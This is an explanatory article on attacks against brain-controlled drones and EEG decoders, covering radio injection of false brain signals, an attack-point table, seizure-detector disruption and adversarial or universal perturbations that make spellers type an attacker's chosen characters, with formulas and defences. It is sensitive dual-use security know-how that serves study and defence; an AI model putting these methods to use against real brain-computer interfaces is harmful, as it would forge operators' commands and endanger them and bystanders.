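# Loss of control integrity in brain-controlled drones under adversarial attack

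## How brain signals steer a drone, and what can be altered on the way

A brain-controlled drone is an uncrewed aircraft that its operator flies through a brain-computer interface (BCI), a system that measures brain activity and infers commands for a device from it. Much of this research began with people who cannot use their hands, and aimed to help them control wheelchairs, artificial limbs and computer cursors. Drones were a harder test of the same methods. Armed forces have since taken an interest, on the argument that a soldier could direct a drone without letting go of a weapon. The Jerusalem Post reported that Alona Barnea, who directs the neurotechnology division at Israel's Defense Ministry, confirmed at a Tel Aviv conference in February 2026 that the ministry is working on brain-controlled drones.

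Brain signals pass through a long chain of electronics and software before they steer a drone. Someone who alters one part of that chain may be able to make the drone do something its operator did not intend. Few experiments on such attacks use a drone in flight. Most use recorded brain signals, simulations or laboratory devices, and how well their results apply to a real drone depends on how closely the tested part resembles the one in that drone.

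### One command, from the scalp to the rotors

*Security in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (López Bernal, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks and countermeasures, divides the work of a BCI into five phases. The brain produces a signal, electrodes capture it, electronics convert it into digital data, a model works out the intended action, and an application carries it out. In a brain-controlled drone, the fifth phase includes the entire aircraft.

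Most systems detect the operator's intention, such as making the drone climb, with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. The signal that gets through the skull is measured in millionths of a volt, and a blink or a clenched jaw easily drowns it out. An amplifier strengthens the signal and a converter turns it into a stream of numbers. Gismelbari, Vixnin and colleagues (2025), in *Human–IoT Interaction via EEG-Based Brain–Computer Interface Using Weak AI Models*, used a 14-channel consumer headset that takes 128 samples a second and sends them to a computer by radio. Electrodes implanted under the skull give a much clearer signal and can also be wireless. *Home Use of a Percutaneous Wireless Intracortical Brain-Computer Interface* describes two people who selected items on a screen using 192-electrode implants with wireless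 transmitters in place of cables.

On the computer, filters strip out slow drift, high-frequency noise and the hum of the mains. Gismelbari and colleagues kept frequencies between about 0.5 and 40 cycles per second, then cut the recording into stretches of five to eight seconds, one for each attempted command. They reduced every stretch to 84 numbers. Most of these were band powers, which measure how strong a given rhythm is at a given electrode:

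P = (1/N) · Σ x(t)²

Here x(t) is the signal from one electrode after a filter has isolated one frequency band, and N is the number of samples in the stretch.

The 84 numbers go to the decoder, the software that maps a stretch of brain signal to a command. That team used a decision tree, which compares one number after another with a threshold until it arrives at "up" or "down". Other groups use neural networks. A decoder gets its thresholds or weights from earlier recordings in which the intended command was known, and most systems need new recordings from each new user. These calibration recordings give an attacker a second place to interfere, which is easy to overlook because they are used before the drone takes off.

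The command then travels to the aircraft, usually by radio again. There a small computer called the flight controller reads the drone's motion sensors many times a second and sets the speed of each rotor. To climb, it speeds up all four rotors. To move forward, it speeds up the rear pair so that the drone tips and slides ahead. The operator commands only a direction, a speed or a task, not the individual rotors.

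The last stage is the operator's view of the drone. Operators need to see what the drone did before they can think the next command, and they often see it only through a camera. In the best-known early flight, the pilots faced away from the quadcopter and watched images from its onboard camera on a screen (University of Minnesota, 2013). Such a screen is part of the controls because what it shows shapes the operator's next brain signal.

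### Three signals an operator can give

Motor imagery is a way of giving commands by imagining a movement, such as closing the left hand. Moving a hand and imagining the movement both weaken certain rhythms over the motor cortex, mainly on the opposite side of the head, and the decoder measures the location and size of this dip. The operator can give a command at any moment and needs no screen, but the dips are faint and differ from person to person. Gismelbari and colleagues put the usual limit at two or three commands and cite estimates that 15 to 30 per cent of users struggle to get reliable control.

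A steady-state visual evoked potential (SSVEP) is a rhythm in the EEG that follows the flicker of the target a person looks at. Several targets on a display flicker at different rates, and each stands for one command. Electrodes at the back of the head, over the visual cortex, pick up the rate of the target the operator is looking at. A common decoding method, canonical correlation analysis, compares the recording with sine waves at each candidate rate and selects the target whose waves match best. Gismelbari and colleagues, summarising earlier work, report that laboratory systems of this type often exceed 90 per cent accuracy with several commands, though they depend on the display and usually on individual calibration. In *Drone control by thought at 3CDSE*, Rowe describes watching a volunteer at a British defence show launch, turn and land a small drone by staring at circles on a screen,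 after a short calibration. He does not name the signal, but a sensor at the back of the head and a set of visual targets are consistent with SSVEP.

The P300 is a brain response that occurs about 300 milliseconds after a rare or awaited stimulus. In a P300 interface, options light up one after another in random order, and the one the operator is waiting for produces the response. A single response is hard to find in the noise, so most systems run through the options several times and average the recordings. This makes the method slow, so it suits choosing from a menu better than steering.

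With SSVEP and P300 control, the command starts with what the operator is looking at, which an attacker could alter. Motor imagery doesn't start with an external stimulus, although its users still steer by what they see. Some drones combine these methods. In *Quadcopter Flight Control Using a Non-invasive Multi-Modal Brain Computer Interface*, Duan, Xie and colleagues (2019) had people steer a real quadcopter left and right by motor imagery and up and down by SSVEP, blinking to switch between the two while it hovered.

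### Direct control and shared control

Under direct control, the decoded signal continuously sets the machine's movement. In *Continuous Three-Dimensional Control of a Virtual Helicopter*, Doud, Lucas and colleagues (2011) converted brain rhythms into forces that pushed a simulated helicopter at every time step. Under shared control, the person gives the goal or direction and onboard software handles the rest. The review *Noninvasive Human-Computer Interface Methods and Applications for Robotic Control* describes an early ground-based example, a robot that took directions from its user through a P300 interface and navigated on its own.

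Real systems lie between these two, and companies building for the field lean towards shared control. Cerebionics, a start-up, decodes only high-level commands such as a change of direction, "confirm" or "abort". Its founder, Agnessa Pedersen, has spent months refining its portable EEG system with users in Ukraine. She told Tech.eu that the software should do nothing when its confidence in a command is low. Because their own results were weak, Gismelbari and colleagues similarly propose using the BCI as a supervisory layer above a drone that stabilises and navigates by itself.

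Shared control suits faint, noisy brain signals because they only have to convey a few commands, but each command has a larger effect. A false "left" under direct control lasts until the next correct reading, and the operator can steer against it, whereas a false "land" under shared control can start a complete manoeuvre, which the onboard software then flies correctly. Attackers can also target the onboard software itself, which is often a neural network that processes images from the drone's camera.

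### How well it works

Most later work refers to a flight in a university gymnasium, described in *Quadcopter control in three-dimensional space using a noninvasive motor imagery-based brain-computer interface* (LaFleur, Cassady and colleagues, 2013). Five people learned to steer a real AR Drone, a consumer quadcopter, towards hanging rings. They wore a 64-electrode EEG cap and imagined using the right hand, the left hand or both to turn the drone and change its height, while it kept up a preset forward motion. Individual pilots reached up to 90.5 per cent of the valid targets, at an average straight-line speed of 0.69 metres per second. However, pilots using EEG managed only 3.1 rings in four minutes, compared with 12.0 for people using a keyboard.

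That comparison comes from *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control* (Willsey, Shah and colleagues, 2025), which reports a far more capable system under very different conditions. Its one participant, a 69-year-old man with a spinal cord injury, had two 96-electrode arrays in the part of the motor cortex that serves the hand. A neural network converted their signals into movements of a virtual hand with three independent finger groups. The position of each group set a speed for a simulated quadcopter. The thumb moved it forward, back and sideways, the index and middle fingers moved it up and down, and the ring and little fingers turned it.

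He flew a fixed obstacle course twelve times in one day, averaging 222 seconds. At his best he passed 18 rings in under three minutes, which Willsey and colleagues call a more than sixfold gain over the 2013 flights. That figure somewhat overstates the implant's advantage, because it compares his best run, in a simulator on a course he could repeat as often as he liked, with people flying a physical aircraft. When the rings appeared at random he passed 28 in ten minutes, still about three and a half times the 2013 rate. Implants have become dependable in other uses, though nobody has shown the same reliability with an aircraft. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement, who used an implant for speech and cursor control for more than 3,800 hours at home with no researcher present.

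Even the good system made mistakes without an attack. When the participant pulled down with his little finger, the other fingers sometimes followed, and then, he said, "the whole thing goes down and to the left instead of just left".

Low-cost systems perform much worse. Gismelbari and colleagues recorded ten people imagining two movements, meant to stand for "hover" and "land", and tested each person with a decoder trained only on the other nine. Accuracy averaged 55.5 per cent, where guessing would give 50, and ranged from 39 to 66. They ran these tests on the recordings afterwards, without flying a drone. With roughly 80 attempts each, guessing would put nearly everyone between 39 and 61 per cent. Only four of the ten scored above that range, though the researchers find it encouraging that most participants beat chance. The test was hard because it allowed no personal calibration, and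 they say a decoder trained on its own user typically reaches 70 to 80 per cent.

The most recent public flight has the highest claimed performance and the least evidence to support it. In late September 2026, the defence start-up NeuroDoctrine had an operator in a Manchester courtyard control three small commercial drones using a dry-electrode headband over the visual cortex. The company claims 98 per cent accuracy, a delay under 300 milliseconds and more than 500 machines per operator. It has published no test data for any of these figures, according to Nexithon Technologies' *NeuroDoctrine flew three drones with a thought. The test file is empty* (2026), a secondary account that takes some of its detail from the magazine *National Defense*. The flight therefore shows little more than that the drones responded. The accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many commands were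 available and how many people were tested, and even at face value it means one command in fifty is wrong. The operator also triggered pre-programmed tasks for the drones to carry out, rather than piloting them directly.

The founder estimates that calibration takes about six hours per person. Cerebionics told Tech.eu that it could take around an hour in an optimistic case, and that recalibration is needed because brain patterns shift from day to day. Each session produces new data that determines how the decoder will behave, and somebody has to store that data and protect it from tampering.

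### Control integrity, and why oversight depends on it

Control integrity is the property that a machine carries out the commands its authorised operator intended, unaltered and unforged. This is broader than the standard computer-security definition of integrity, used by López Bernal and colleagues, under which information stays unaltered from its source to its destination. A BCI can meet that standard and still produce a command its operator did not intend. If someone changes the flicker on an SSVEP display, the brain responds to the false flicker, the electrodes record the response accurately, and every later link passes it on intact, but the drone still does the wrong thing.

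Control integrity can fail independently of availability, privacy and physical safety. Availability means that the system works when an authorised person needs it. In Pedersen's example, jamming, the BCI runs normally but the link to the drone is down, so commands are lost but none are forged. Privacy fails when an eavesdropper copies the operator's brain signals. This doesn't affect the drone's flight at the time, although a copied signal may be useful later for forging a command. López Bernal and colleagues limit physical safety to harm to the BCI user's body, which is too narrow for an aircraft that can hit a bystander. A drone can injure someone while obeying its operator, and a forged "hover" command can break control integrity without hurting anybody.

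Ordinary decoding errors complicate this, since a misread command also departs from what the operator meant. Noise determines when these errors occur and which commands they produce, whereas an attacker may choose both. It can be very hard to tell the two apart from outside. The decoder in the ten-person study was wrong almost half the time, so one more wrong command would not be a sign of an attack. A reliable decoder protects its user partly because wrong commands are rare enough to stand out.

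Human oversight is a person's ability to see what a machine is doing, judge it and stop or correct it in time. Most machines have a stop button that is separate from the part that might go wrong, but a brain-controlled drone may not. If the same decoder that steers the drone also reads the pilot's "abort" command, an attacker who controls the decoder's output can block the abort. The pilot also relies on the camera picture to see and judge the flight, and an attacker may be able to tamper with that too. Even at the 2013 drone's modest speed, an aircraft travels about three and a half metres before the decoder has a complete five-second stretch of EEG from which to read a correction.

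The main argument for putting brain-control systems on armed drones is that they keep a human in the decision. NeuroDoctrine's founder, Zied Tayeb, makes this argument, holding that nobody can trust fully autonomous systems with weapons. But a neural link keeps a human in the decision only if the commands reaching the aircraft are the human's own. If they are not, the arrangement is arguably worse than open autonomy, because the record will attribute orders to a person who never gave them. Intact commands do not guarantee oversight either. An operator with 500 drones could have every command carried out exactly and still not know what most of them are doing.

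### Points of attack

The access an attacker needs varies widely along the chain. For some attacks, they need a radio within range; for others, they must have influenced the decoder's training months earlier. The table follows the order of the chain and extends the kinds of attack catalogued by López Bernal and colleagues to the aircraft.

| Point of attack | What the attacker alters | Access needed |
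|---|---|---|
| Stimuli in front of the operator | The flicker or flashes that evoke the brain signal | Control of the display or its software, or a light source in the operator's view |
| Electrodes and amplifier | The electrical signal before it becomes data | Closeness to the headset with a suitable transmitter, or a chance to tamper with the device |
| Link from headset to computer | Brain data on its way to the decoder, including old recordings sent again | Radio range and a weak or missing check on who is sending, or a foothold on the receiving computer |
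| Decoder input | Small changes to the data that lead to a wrong command | A way to modify the signal or data, and usually some knowledge of the decoder or a similar one |
| Decoder training and calibration | The rules the decoder learns | Ability to add or change training data, or to replace the model file |
| Link from computer to drone | The command itself | Radio range and a way past the link's protection, or control of the operator's computer |
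| Onboard flight software | How the drone reads its surroundings or carries out a task | Ability to change the software or its training, or to place objects in the camera's view |
| Operator's view | Camera pictures, status readings or advice on the screen | Access to the video link or the display software |

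## Radio signals that crashed a brain-controlled drone

In November 2023, Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in *Brain-Hack* that they had crashed a brain-controlled drone by radio. They transmitted a signal that the EEG equipment picked up and recorded as brain activity. They tested the method on a research-grade EEG system from Neuroelectrics, an open-source one from OpenBCI, and the Muse, a consumer headband. They could also use it to enter any character they wanted on a virtual keyboard controlled by brain signals, and to produce false readings in a program that tells people how deeply they are meditating.

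Other researchers had already warned of such attacks. López Bernal and colleagues listed attackers who transmit electromagnetic noise to drown out brain signals, or who feed a BCI synthetic signals in place of real ones. A review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021), quotes a warning that on a battlefield weak brain signals "could potentially be jammed". The MIT team built a working attack that injects signals at the electrodes. Earlier methods required access to at least the EEG data stream, so the attacker first had to get into the headset, the link or the computer. With radio injection, the attacker mainly needs to be close enough.

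### How a radio wave becomes a brain signal

The wires between the electrodes and the amplifier are there to carry brain signals, but any wire in a radio field also acts as an antenna and picks up a small voltage. This alone does little harm. A radio wave swings back and forth many millions of times a second, whereas the rhythms a decoder looks for repeat a few dozen times at most, and the filters throw away anything much faster. An attacker therefore has to carry a slow wave in on a fast one. Amplitude modulation, the method behind AM radio, does this by making the fast wave stronger and weaker in the shape of the slow one:

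s(t) = A · [1 + k · m(t)] · cos(2πft)

Here m(t) is the false brain wave, f is the frequency of the radio wave, A is its strength, and k sets how deeply the false brain wave modulates the radio wave.

A perfect amplifier would enlarge s(t) without changing its shape, and the filters would still remove it. Real amplifiers are slightly non-linear, which means that their output does not grow in exact proportion to their input. Xie (2025), in *Radio Adversarial Attacks on EMG-based Gesture Recognition Networks*, adapts the MIT method to an armband that reads muscle signals, and writes the output as the ordinary amplified input plus further terms, the first of which depends on the input's square:

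output = a₁ · x + a₂ · x² + …

The squared term makes the attack possible. A fast wave spends as much time below zero as above it, so it averages out to nothing, but its square is never negative and averages one half. If s(t) takes the place of x, the squared term leaves a slow signal behind:

½ · a₂ · A² · [1 + 2k · m(t) + k² · m(t)²]

The filter that removes slow drift removes the constant part. The part with 2k · m(t) is a copy of the false brain wave at its original low frequency, which the filters let through. The last part distorts the copy. Hossen, Tu and Hei (2023) describe distortion of this general kind in *A First Look at the Security of EEG-based Systems and Intelligent Algorithms*. When they transmitted a pure tone at an EEG device, the recording contained the tone and some other frequencies.

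From here on, the equipment works normally. The converter digitises the sum of the real and false waves, and the decoder searches it for a command. A single electrode's voltage doesn't show which part came from the brain and which from a transmitter.

*Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (Bagley, Rose and colleagues, 2026), a review of security in neurotechnology, describes an injected signal fully overriding the user's own. This can happen if the false signal is strong enough, which takes little voltage because EEG is so faint. A few dozen millionths of a volt on the wire can exceed the rhythm the decoder is meant to detect. Band power grows with the square of the voltage, so a false rhythm four times as large as the real one carries sixteen times the power. An SSVEP decoder would then pick the attacker's flicker rate, whatever the operator was looking at. The operator's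 attempt to correct the error would pass through the same amplifier and be overridden in the same way.

EEG's faintness matters because stronger signals are harder to drown out by radio. Muscle signals are a hundred to a thousand times stronger than EEG, and Xie considers it infeasible to drown them out this way. Xie's attack instead adds small disturbances computed to mislead one particular decoder, and the attacker has to know how that decoder works internally.

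Motor imagery may also be harder to forge than SSVEP. It relies on a dip that occurs mainly on one side of the head, while a single transmitter tends to put much the same wave on every lead. Bagley and colleagues say that, in general, a system that compares electrodes with one another is harder to fool with forged signals. An attacker could still mask the dip with noise, but that would block or scramble commands without letting the attacker choose which one the drone receives.

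Encryption does not prevent this attack, because the headset encrypts the signal only after amplifying and digitizing it. Encryption hides the data from eavesdroppers and can reveal changes made in transit, but the false wave is already part of the data, so the headset encrypts it with everything else and the receiving computer decrypts it intact. *E-MagDiP* (Kalupahana, Ranjan and Peh, 2026), a privacy project at the National University of Singapore, relies on the same effect. It uses radio to add random noise to people's EEG as the headset records it, so that anyone who later analyses a whole group's data cannot pick out one person. The system then encrypts the noisy data for transmission, and the noise is still present when the data arrives.

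### What the attacker controlled

The keyboard result is the most informative of the three about control integrity, because an attacker has to select the command to make a keyboard type any chosen character. A crash is weaker evidence of control, since a drone can crash just because its commands are garbled. Strong radio interference can also disrupt a drone's own electronics without involving a brain signal. The keyboard and the meditation program involved no aircraft, so their results make it likely that the drone attack also went through the EEG equipment.

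The paper's abstract reports success in every case, but gives no number of trials, success rate or distance, and does not describe the drone or how it moved before it crashed. It is therefore unclear how reliable the attack is, and whether the attacker could have steered the drone or only crashed it.

Whether an attacker could do more than crash the drone probably depends on whether it uses shared or direct control. Choosing a task under shared control is much like choosing a letter on a keyboard, so the MIT team's success with the speller suggests that an attacker could choose the task too. Under direct control, the attacker would have to keep changing the false signal while watching how the drone responded. Nobody seems to have demonstrated either attack on a drone.

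Some designers propose using EEG to monitor an operator's attention or fatigue as well as to take commands. If a radio signal can make a meditation program report a calm that the wearer does not feel, it might also make an exhausted operator look alert.

### A watermelon and six seizure detectors

Hossen and colleagues presented their experiment in July 2023, four months before the MIT paper appeared. To test whether injected signals could mislead medical software, they attached EEG electrodes to a watermelon and transmitted from about one metre away. They used the watermelon in place of a head for safety, and because its surface conducts electricity much as a scalp does. Some of the signals were simple tones or square waves, and others were random noise restricted to the frequency range of a particular brain rhythm.

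The team did the rest of the experiment on a computer. They scaled the recorded interference to a size similar to that of the signals in a public collection of 500 EEG recordings, a fifth of which showed epileptic seizures. They then added it to the recordings set aside for testing and ran six seizure-detection programs on the result.

The programs had classified between 97 and 99 per cent of the clean recordings correctly. With noise in the range of the slow theta rhythm, their accuracy fell to between 20 and 67 per cent. Two of them scored exactly 20 per cent, the score a program would get by labelling every recording a seizure. The effect of noise in the range of the faster alpha rhythm varied more between programs. Three stayed at 94 per cent or better, while the one neural network dropped to 22. Hossen and colleagues say their method works without any knowledge of the program under attack.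 They did cause damage without that knowledge, but the damage varied so much between programs that an attacker who lacked it could hardly predict the result.

Most of the errors were healthy recordings classed as seizures. The researchers left it to future work to test whether an attacker could choose the outcome, for example by hiding a real seizure. They also did not record a person's brain signal and the interference together. Because they set the strength of the interference themselves, their figures show how the software performs with a given amount of it, but not how much a transmitter one metre away would add to the EEG of someone wearing the cap.

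Both teams claim to have been first. Hossen and colleagues were earlier to inject false signals into EEG equipment by radio, and the MIT team went further by taking over working BCIs. For a drone, the two experiments complement each other reasonably well. Hossen and colleagues show how badly shapeless interference can disrupt a decoder, and the MIT team shows that an attacker can shape interference to make the decoder output chosen commands.

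### Three metres from the operator

Bagley and colleagues say the MIT attack has a range of about three metres and works through walls. Vicki Xu, a Harvard student who wrote a popular account of the experiment, adds that distance and obstructions weakened it. Both can be right, since a wall may absorb part of the signal and still let enough through for the attack to work. The formula above also suggests a short range. The false brain wave depends on A², so when the radio wave reaching the wires is half as strong, the copy that comes out of the amplifier is only a quarter as strong.

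Xie's results with muscle signals follow this pattern. At one metre, the attack cut the accuracy of a seven-gesture decoder from 97.8 to 58.3 per cent and made it output the wrong gesture the attacker wanted in 25.6 per cent of cases. At three metres, accuracy was above 85 per cent.

The Singapore experiments come closest to independently replicating the MIT work, although they injected noise rather than forged commands. Ten people wore an OpenBCI headset and looked at flickering targets while a transmitter one to four metres away added noise to their EEG, at radio levels within the safety rules for human exposure. The noise in the recordings averaged 28.8 microvolts with the radio on and 21.5 without it. If the radio noise was independent of the background noise, it contributed about 19 microvolts, which is comparable to the EEG signal itself.

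Distance made no clear difference, even when the team moved the transmitter as far as ten metres from one wearer. This is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. Much of the noise was present without any radio signal, which would make the effect of distance harder to see, and reflections from room walls may also have reduced that effect. So a headset can pick up interference from beyond three metres, but no published test shows anyone forging commands from that far away.

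In the same study, a gel model of a head, wired to a signal generator, picked up nearly twice as much noise as the person did, which Kalupahana and colleagues attribute to the extra wires. This is a reason for caution about results from any substitute head, including the watermelon. The researchers also report that the added noise had little effect on how well software recognised which target people were looking at. Noise spread evenly over all frequencies is a poor way to disturb a decoder that detects a few exact rhythms, so an attacker would do better to imitate those rhythms, as the MIT team did.

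All these distances are between the attacker and the person wearing the headset, and the drone can be anywhere. If the pilot is in a guarded building far from the aircraft, an attacker with a range of three metres has to be in the same room or the next one, or have hidden a transmitter there. A soldier who flies a drone from a trench is unlikely to have an enemy so close. Public demonstrations are easier to attack, and a visitor at the British defence show that Rowe described could have stood within range. Hossen and colleagues expect that more power and a directional antenna would extend the range somewhat, but they did not test this, and a stronger transmitter is also easier to detect.

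The three devices in the MIT study vary widely in price and use, which suggests that the weakness is common to EEG hardware rather than a fault in one product. But none was a military model, and a manufacturer that expects jamming may shield its headset better. Implants should be harder to interfere with because the skull weakens outside signals. However, Bagley and colleagues point out that any equipment outside the skull reintroduces weaknesses.

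No independent team appears to have repeated the MIT attack on a drone, and there seems to be no other published attack on a real brain-controlled drone. If so, the only direct evidence so far that someone could bring down such an aircraft through its operator's EEG is one laboratory's demonstration, though other groups have confirmed the underlying physics on other targets.

### Defences at the headset

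The most obvious defence is a conductive shield around the wires and electronics, which weakens the radio wave before it reaches the amplifier but adds weight to a device that a person has to wear. Hossen and colleagues cite earlier work in which deliberate interference still got into shielded sensors, and note that even a shielded room may not remove every source of noise from an EEG. A soldier in the field cannot work from a shielded room, and a shield on the device can never enclose the whole circuit because the electrodes have to touch the skin.

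Active electrodes have a small amplifier at the scalp that strengthens the brain signal before it travels along the wire, so any interference the wire picks up is smaller by comparison. According to Kalupahana and colleagues, the two 2023 attack papers between them propose shielding and active electrodes. However, the amplifier in an active electrode is itself a non-linear component with a short lead, and it may recover some of the false wave on its own.

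A filter in front of the amplifier could block the fast radio wave before the squared term produces the slow copy. Once the copy exists, it lies in the same frequency range as real brain activity, so a filter after the amplifier that removed it would remove the operator's signal too. The watermelon study contains a partial test of this second kind of filter, because all its recordings went through one before they reached the seizure detectors. When the injected tone lay just above the filter's upper limit, five of the six detectors still scored 93 per cent or more, but the sixth fell to 40 per cent. Noise inside the brain's frequency range passed through the filter.

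The attack papers also propose common-mode rejection, which subtracts any signal that appears on all channels at once. It should work best against a single transmitter that affects every lead equally. In practice, leads differ in length and position, so some of the false wave will remain. The subtraction also removes any real brain activity that the channels share. The method needs more than one channel, so it won't work on consumer headsets with only one recording electrode.

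A reference channel would detect the attack more directly. The headset would carry a spare lead that picks up radio interference but no brain signal, so any rhythm on that lead that resembled brain activity could only have come from outside. Engineers have proposed ways to detect injected interference in other kinds of sensor, and in some cases to recover the original reading. Recovery looks difficult for EEG. The difference between the gel head and the human wearer suggests that pickup depends heavily on what the wires are attached to, so a spare lead would not receive quite the same false wave as the real ones, and subtracting it would leave an error. The spare lead might still serve as an alarm, which would be useful because the headset's wireless link may give no warning. Kalupahana and colleagues found that the radio signal caused almost no loss of data packets with the gel head at one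 metre.

None of these measures appears to have been tested in published work against false brain waves aimed at a headset someone is wearing. Hossen and colleagues discuss shielding and detection without trying them, and Bagley and colleagues recommend layers of protection, including shielding and interference sensors, only in general terms for neurotechnology as a whole. A convincing test would send the same false commands to protected and unprotected headsets at several distances and count how many got through. It would also need to check that the protection leaves ordinary control intact, because EEG equipment is so sensitive that a badly designed defence could damage the signal it protects. Changes to the interface proposed in the attack papers, such as switching the flicker rates often so that an attacker cannot prepare the right rhythm, belong with the software checks for false signals.

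An attacker could also exploit an alarm. Bagley and colleagues describe sensors that halt a device when they detect abnormal electromagnetic conditions. On a brain-controlled drone, this would block the operator's commands as well as forged ones, and anyone with a transmitter in range could trigger it on purpose. The attacker could no longer choose what the drone does but could still cut the operator off for as long as the transmitter stayed on.

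## Small perturbations and hidden triggers in EEG decoders

The MIT radio attack added a false rhythm strong enough to compete with the real one. An attacker who knows how a decoder weighs its input can succeed with an adversarial perturbation, a much smaller change computed to make the model give a wrong output. The idea comes from image recognition, where researchers added a faint computed pattern to a picture of a panda and a model classified it as a gibbon. Zhang and Wu (2019), in *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, applied the idea to EEG decoders and believe they were the first to do so.

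Wu's group at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan has since done much of the work, including every attack whose results appear below. In these experiments, the researchers altered recorded EEG on a computer and used no drones.

### Computing a perturbation

Training a decoder means lowering its loss, a number that is large when the decoder gives the correct command a low probability. The training software works out the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each of the decoder's weights rose slightly, and adjusts the weights accordingly. An attacker does the same calculation for the input. The result shows, for every value in the recording, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The attacker then moves every value a little in the harmful direction:

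x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the recorded signal, y is the correct command, L is the loss and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the signal. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, and ε sets its size. This method, called the fast gradient sign method, needs only one gradient calculation. Projected gradient descent, a stronger method, takes many smaller steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and bringing any value that has moved further than ε from the original back within that limit. To make the decoder output a particular command rather than any wrong one, the attacker changes the signal to reduce the loss for that command.

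A simple linear decoder shows why the change can be so small. One second of EEG from 22 electrodes, at 250 samples a second, has 5,500 values. Suppose the decoder multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses "left" if the total is above zero and "right" if it is below. Suppose also that all the weights have the same size w, though some are positive and others negative. An attacker who raises the values with positive weights by ε and lowers the others by ε moves the total by

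5,500 · ε · w

because every change pushes the same way. Random noise that moves each value up or down by ε mostly cancels itself out, and its typical effect on the total is only

√5,500 · ε · w ≈ 74 · ε · w

The aligned change therefore moves the output about 74 times as far as noise of the same size. If the decoder's total for a signal is f, the attacker can reverse the decision by changing each value by slightly more than |f| / (5,500 · w).

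With 5,500 values, the ratio can be at most 74. An attacker has less leverage over a decoder that relies on a few of those values and largely ignores the rest. Real decoders are rarely linear, but most behave almost linearly for small changes to a given signal, and the gradient describes that behaviour.

To calculate the gradient exactly, an attacker needs access to the decoder's weights, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* calls white-box access. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has the training data but not the model, and can train a substitute decoder on the same data. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send signals to the decoder and observe its outputs, and uses these to train the substitute. Substitutes are useful because a perturbation computed for one model often fools another that does the same task, a property called transferability. Zhang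 and Wu attacked three neural networks under all three conditions.

### Perturbations prepared in advance

Zhang and Wu's method needed a complete stretch of EEG to compute the perturbation for it, and by then it was too late to add the perturbation. Wu, in *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces are Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks*, compares this with attacking a spoken command. If an attacker has to record the whole command before designing the noise, the phone will have received the command before the noise is ready.

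Liu, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, removed this obstacle with a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker computes once and can then add to any signal. They start with a blank pattern v and a collection of recordings. They add v to the recordings, use the gradient to adjust it so that the decoder does worse on average, trim any value that exceeds a set limit, and repeat. In symbols, they look for the v that maximises

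average of L(x + v, y), with every value of v between −ξ and ξ

The attacker has nothing left to compute during the attack, and can add the finished pattern as soon as a signal begins.

Liu and colleagues tested the pattern on recordings of nine people who imagined moving the left hand, the right hand, both feet or the tongue. Three neural networks, each trained on the person it was tested on, got between 50 and 74 per cent right. The pattern was limited to about a fifth of the signal's normal variation. With the pattern added, all three networks scored 25 or 26 per cent, where guessing would give 25. Random noise within the same limit left them at 47 to 68 per cent. A decoder that gives the same answer every time would also score exactly 25 per cent, and the researchers found that the networks tended to put the attacked signals in one class.

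Patterns didn't always transfer from one network to another. One computed on DeepCNN lowered the score of EEGNet, a compact network designed for EEG, from 61 to 31 per cent. But a pattern computed on EEGNet left DeepCNN at 49 per cent, compared with 50 without an attack.

Liu and colleagues also tried a simpler pattern that was the same on every electrode, which matters for radio attacks because they tend to affect every lead alike. It cut EEGNet's accuracy to 36 per cent but did not lower that of the other two networks. When the networks decoded signals from people they had not been trained on, the pattern lowered the accuracy of all three, from 44–47 per cent to 33–38 per cent. A radio attacker would therefore lose much of the advantage of a computed perturbation, especially against a decoder trained on the person using it.

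### Making a speller write the attacker's letter

In these tests, the pattern only had to cause a decoding error. In *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) used prepared patterns to make a speller write text they chose. They attacked conventional decoders rather than neural networks because most working spellers used them.

Their P300 speller shows 36 characters in a six-by-six grid and flashes the rows and columns in random order. It selects the character where the row and column that evoke the strongest P300 cross. The team used recordings of two people in which every row and column flashed 15 times per character, so each character took 31.5 seconds.

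To build their pattern, they collected the training signals that followed flashes of the wrong rows and columns. For each signal, they computed the gradient that would push the decoder towards detecting a P300, then scaled the gradients to the same length and added them up. The attacker adds this pattern to the EEG when the row and column containing the attacker's chosen letter flash, so the decoder detects P300s for that row and column.

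Before the attack, the speller got 91 per cent of the first user's characters right and 93 per cent of the second's. Under attack, it wrote the attacker's character 95 per cent of the time for the first user and 91 per cent for the second, and the user's own character 4 and 5 per cent of the time. Random noise of the same energy made almost no difference. The EEG had more than a hundred times the power of the attack pattern, even while the pattern was present.

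Repeating the flashes protects a P300 user against noise, but it also helped the attacker, because each flash was another chance to add the pattern. With five flashes per row and column instead of fifteen, the attacker's success rates were lower, at 83 and 71 per cent. The team repeated the experiment on recordings of eight people with ALS, and Wu reports that the attack made the speller almost completely useless for four of them.

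The SSVEP speller has 40 characters, each flickering at a different rate, from 8 to 15.8 Hz in steps of 0.2 Hz. Its decoder uses canonical correlation analysis, which recalculates the best combination of electrodes for each signal. From recordings of 35 people, the team chose the eight whose signals the decoder classified most accurately, at 80 to 90 per cent. They used a sixth of each person's recordings to compute one pattern for each character and tested the patterns on the rest.

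For three of the eight users, the speller wrote the attacker's character practically every time. For the others, it did so 95, 91, 75, 58 and 17 per cent of the time. The team's only explanation for the last person's resistance is "individual differences". When they magnified a pattern ten times, it looked like a rhythm at the flicker rate of the attacker's character, so the attack works on the same principle as a forged radio rhythm. But a plain sine wave of about the same power, at one of the flicker rates picked at random, only lowered users' scores to between 48 and 84 per cent. The computed patterns probably did better partly because they fitted each person's signals and varied from electrode to electrode.

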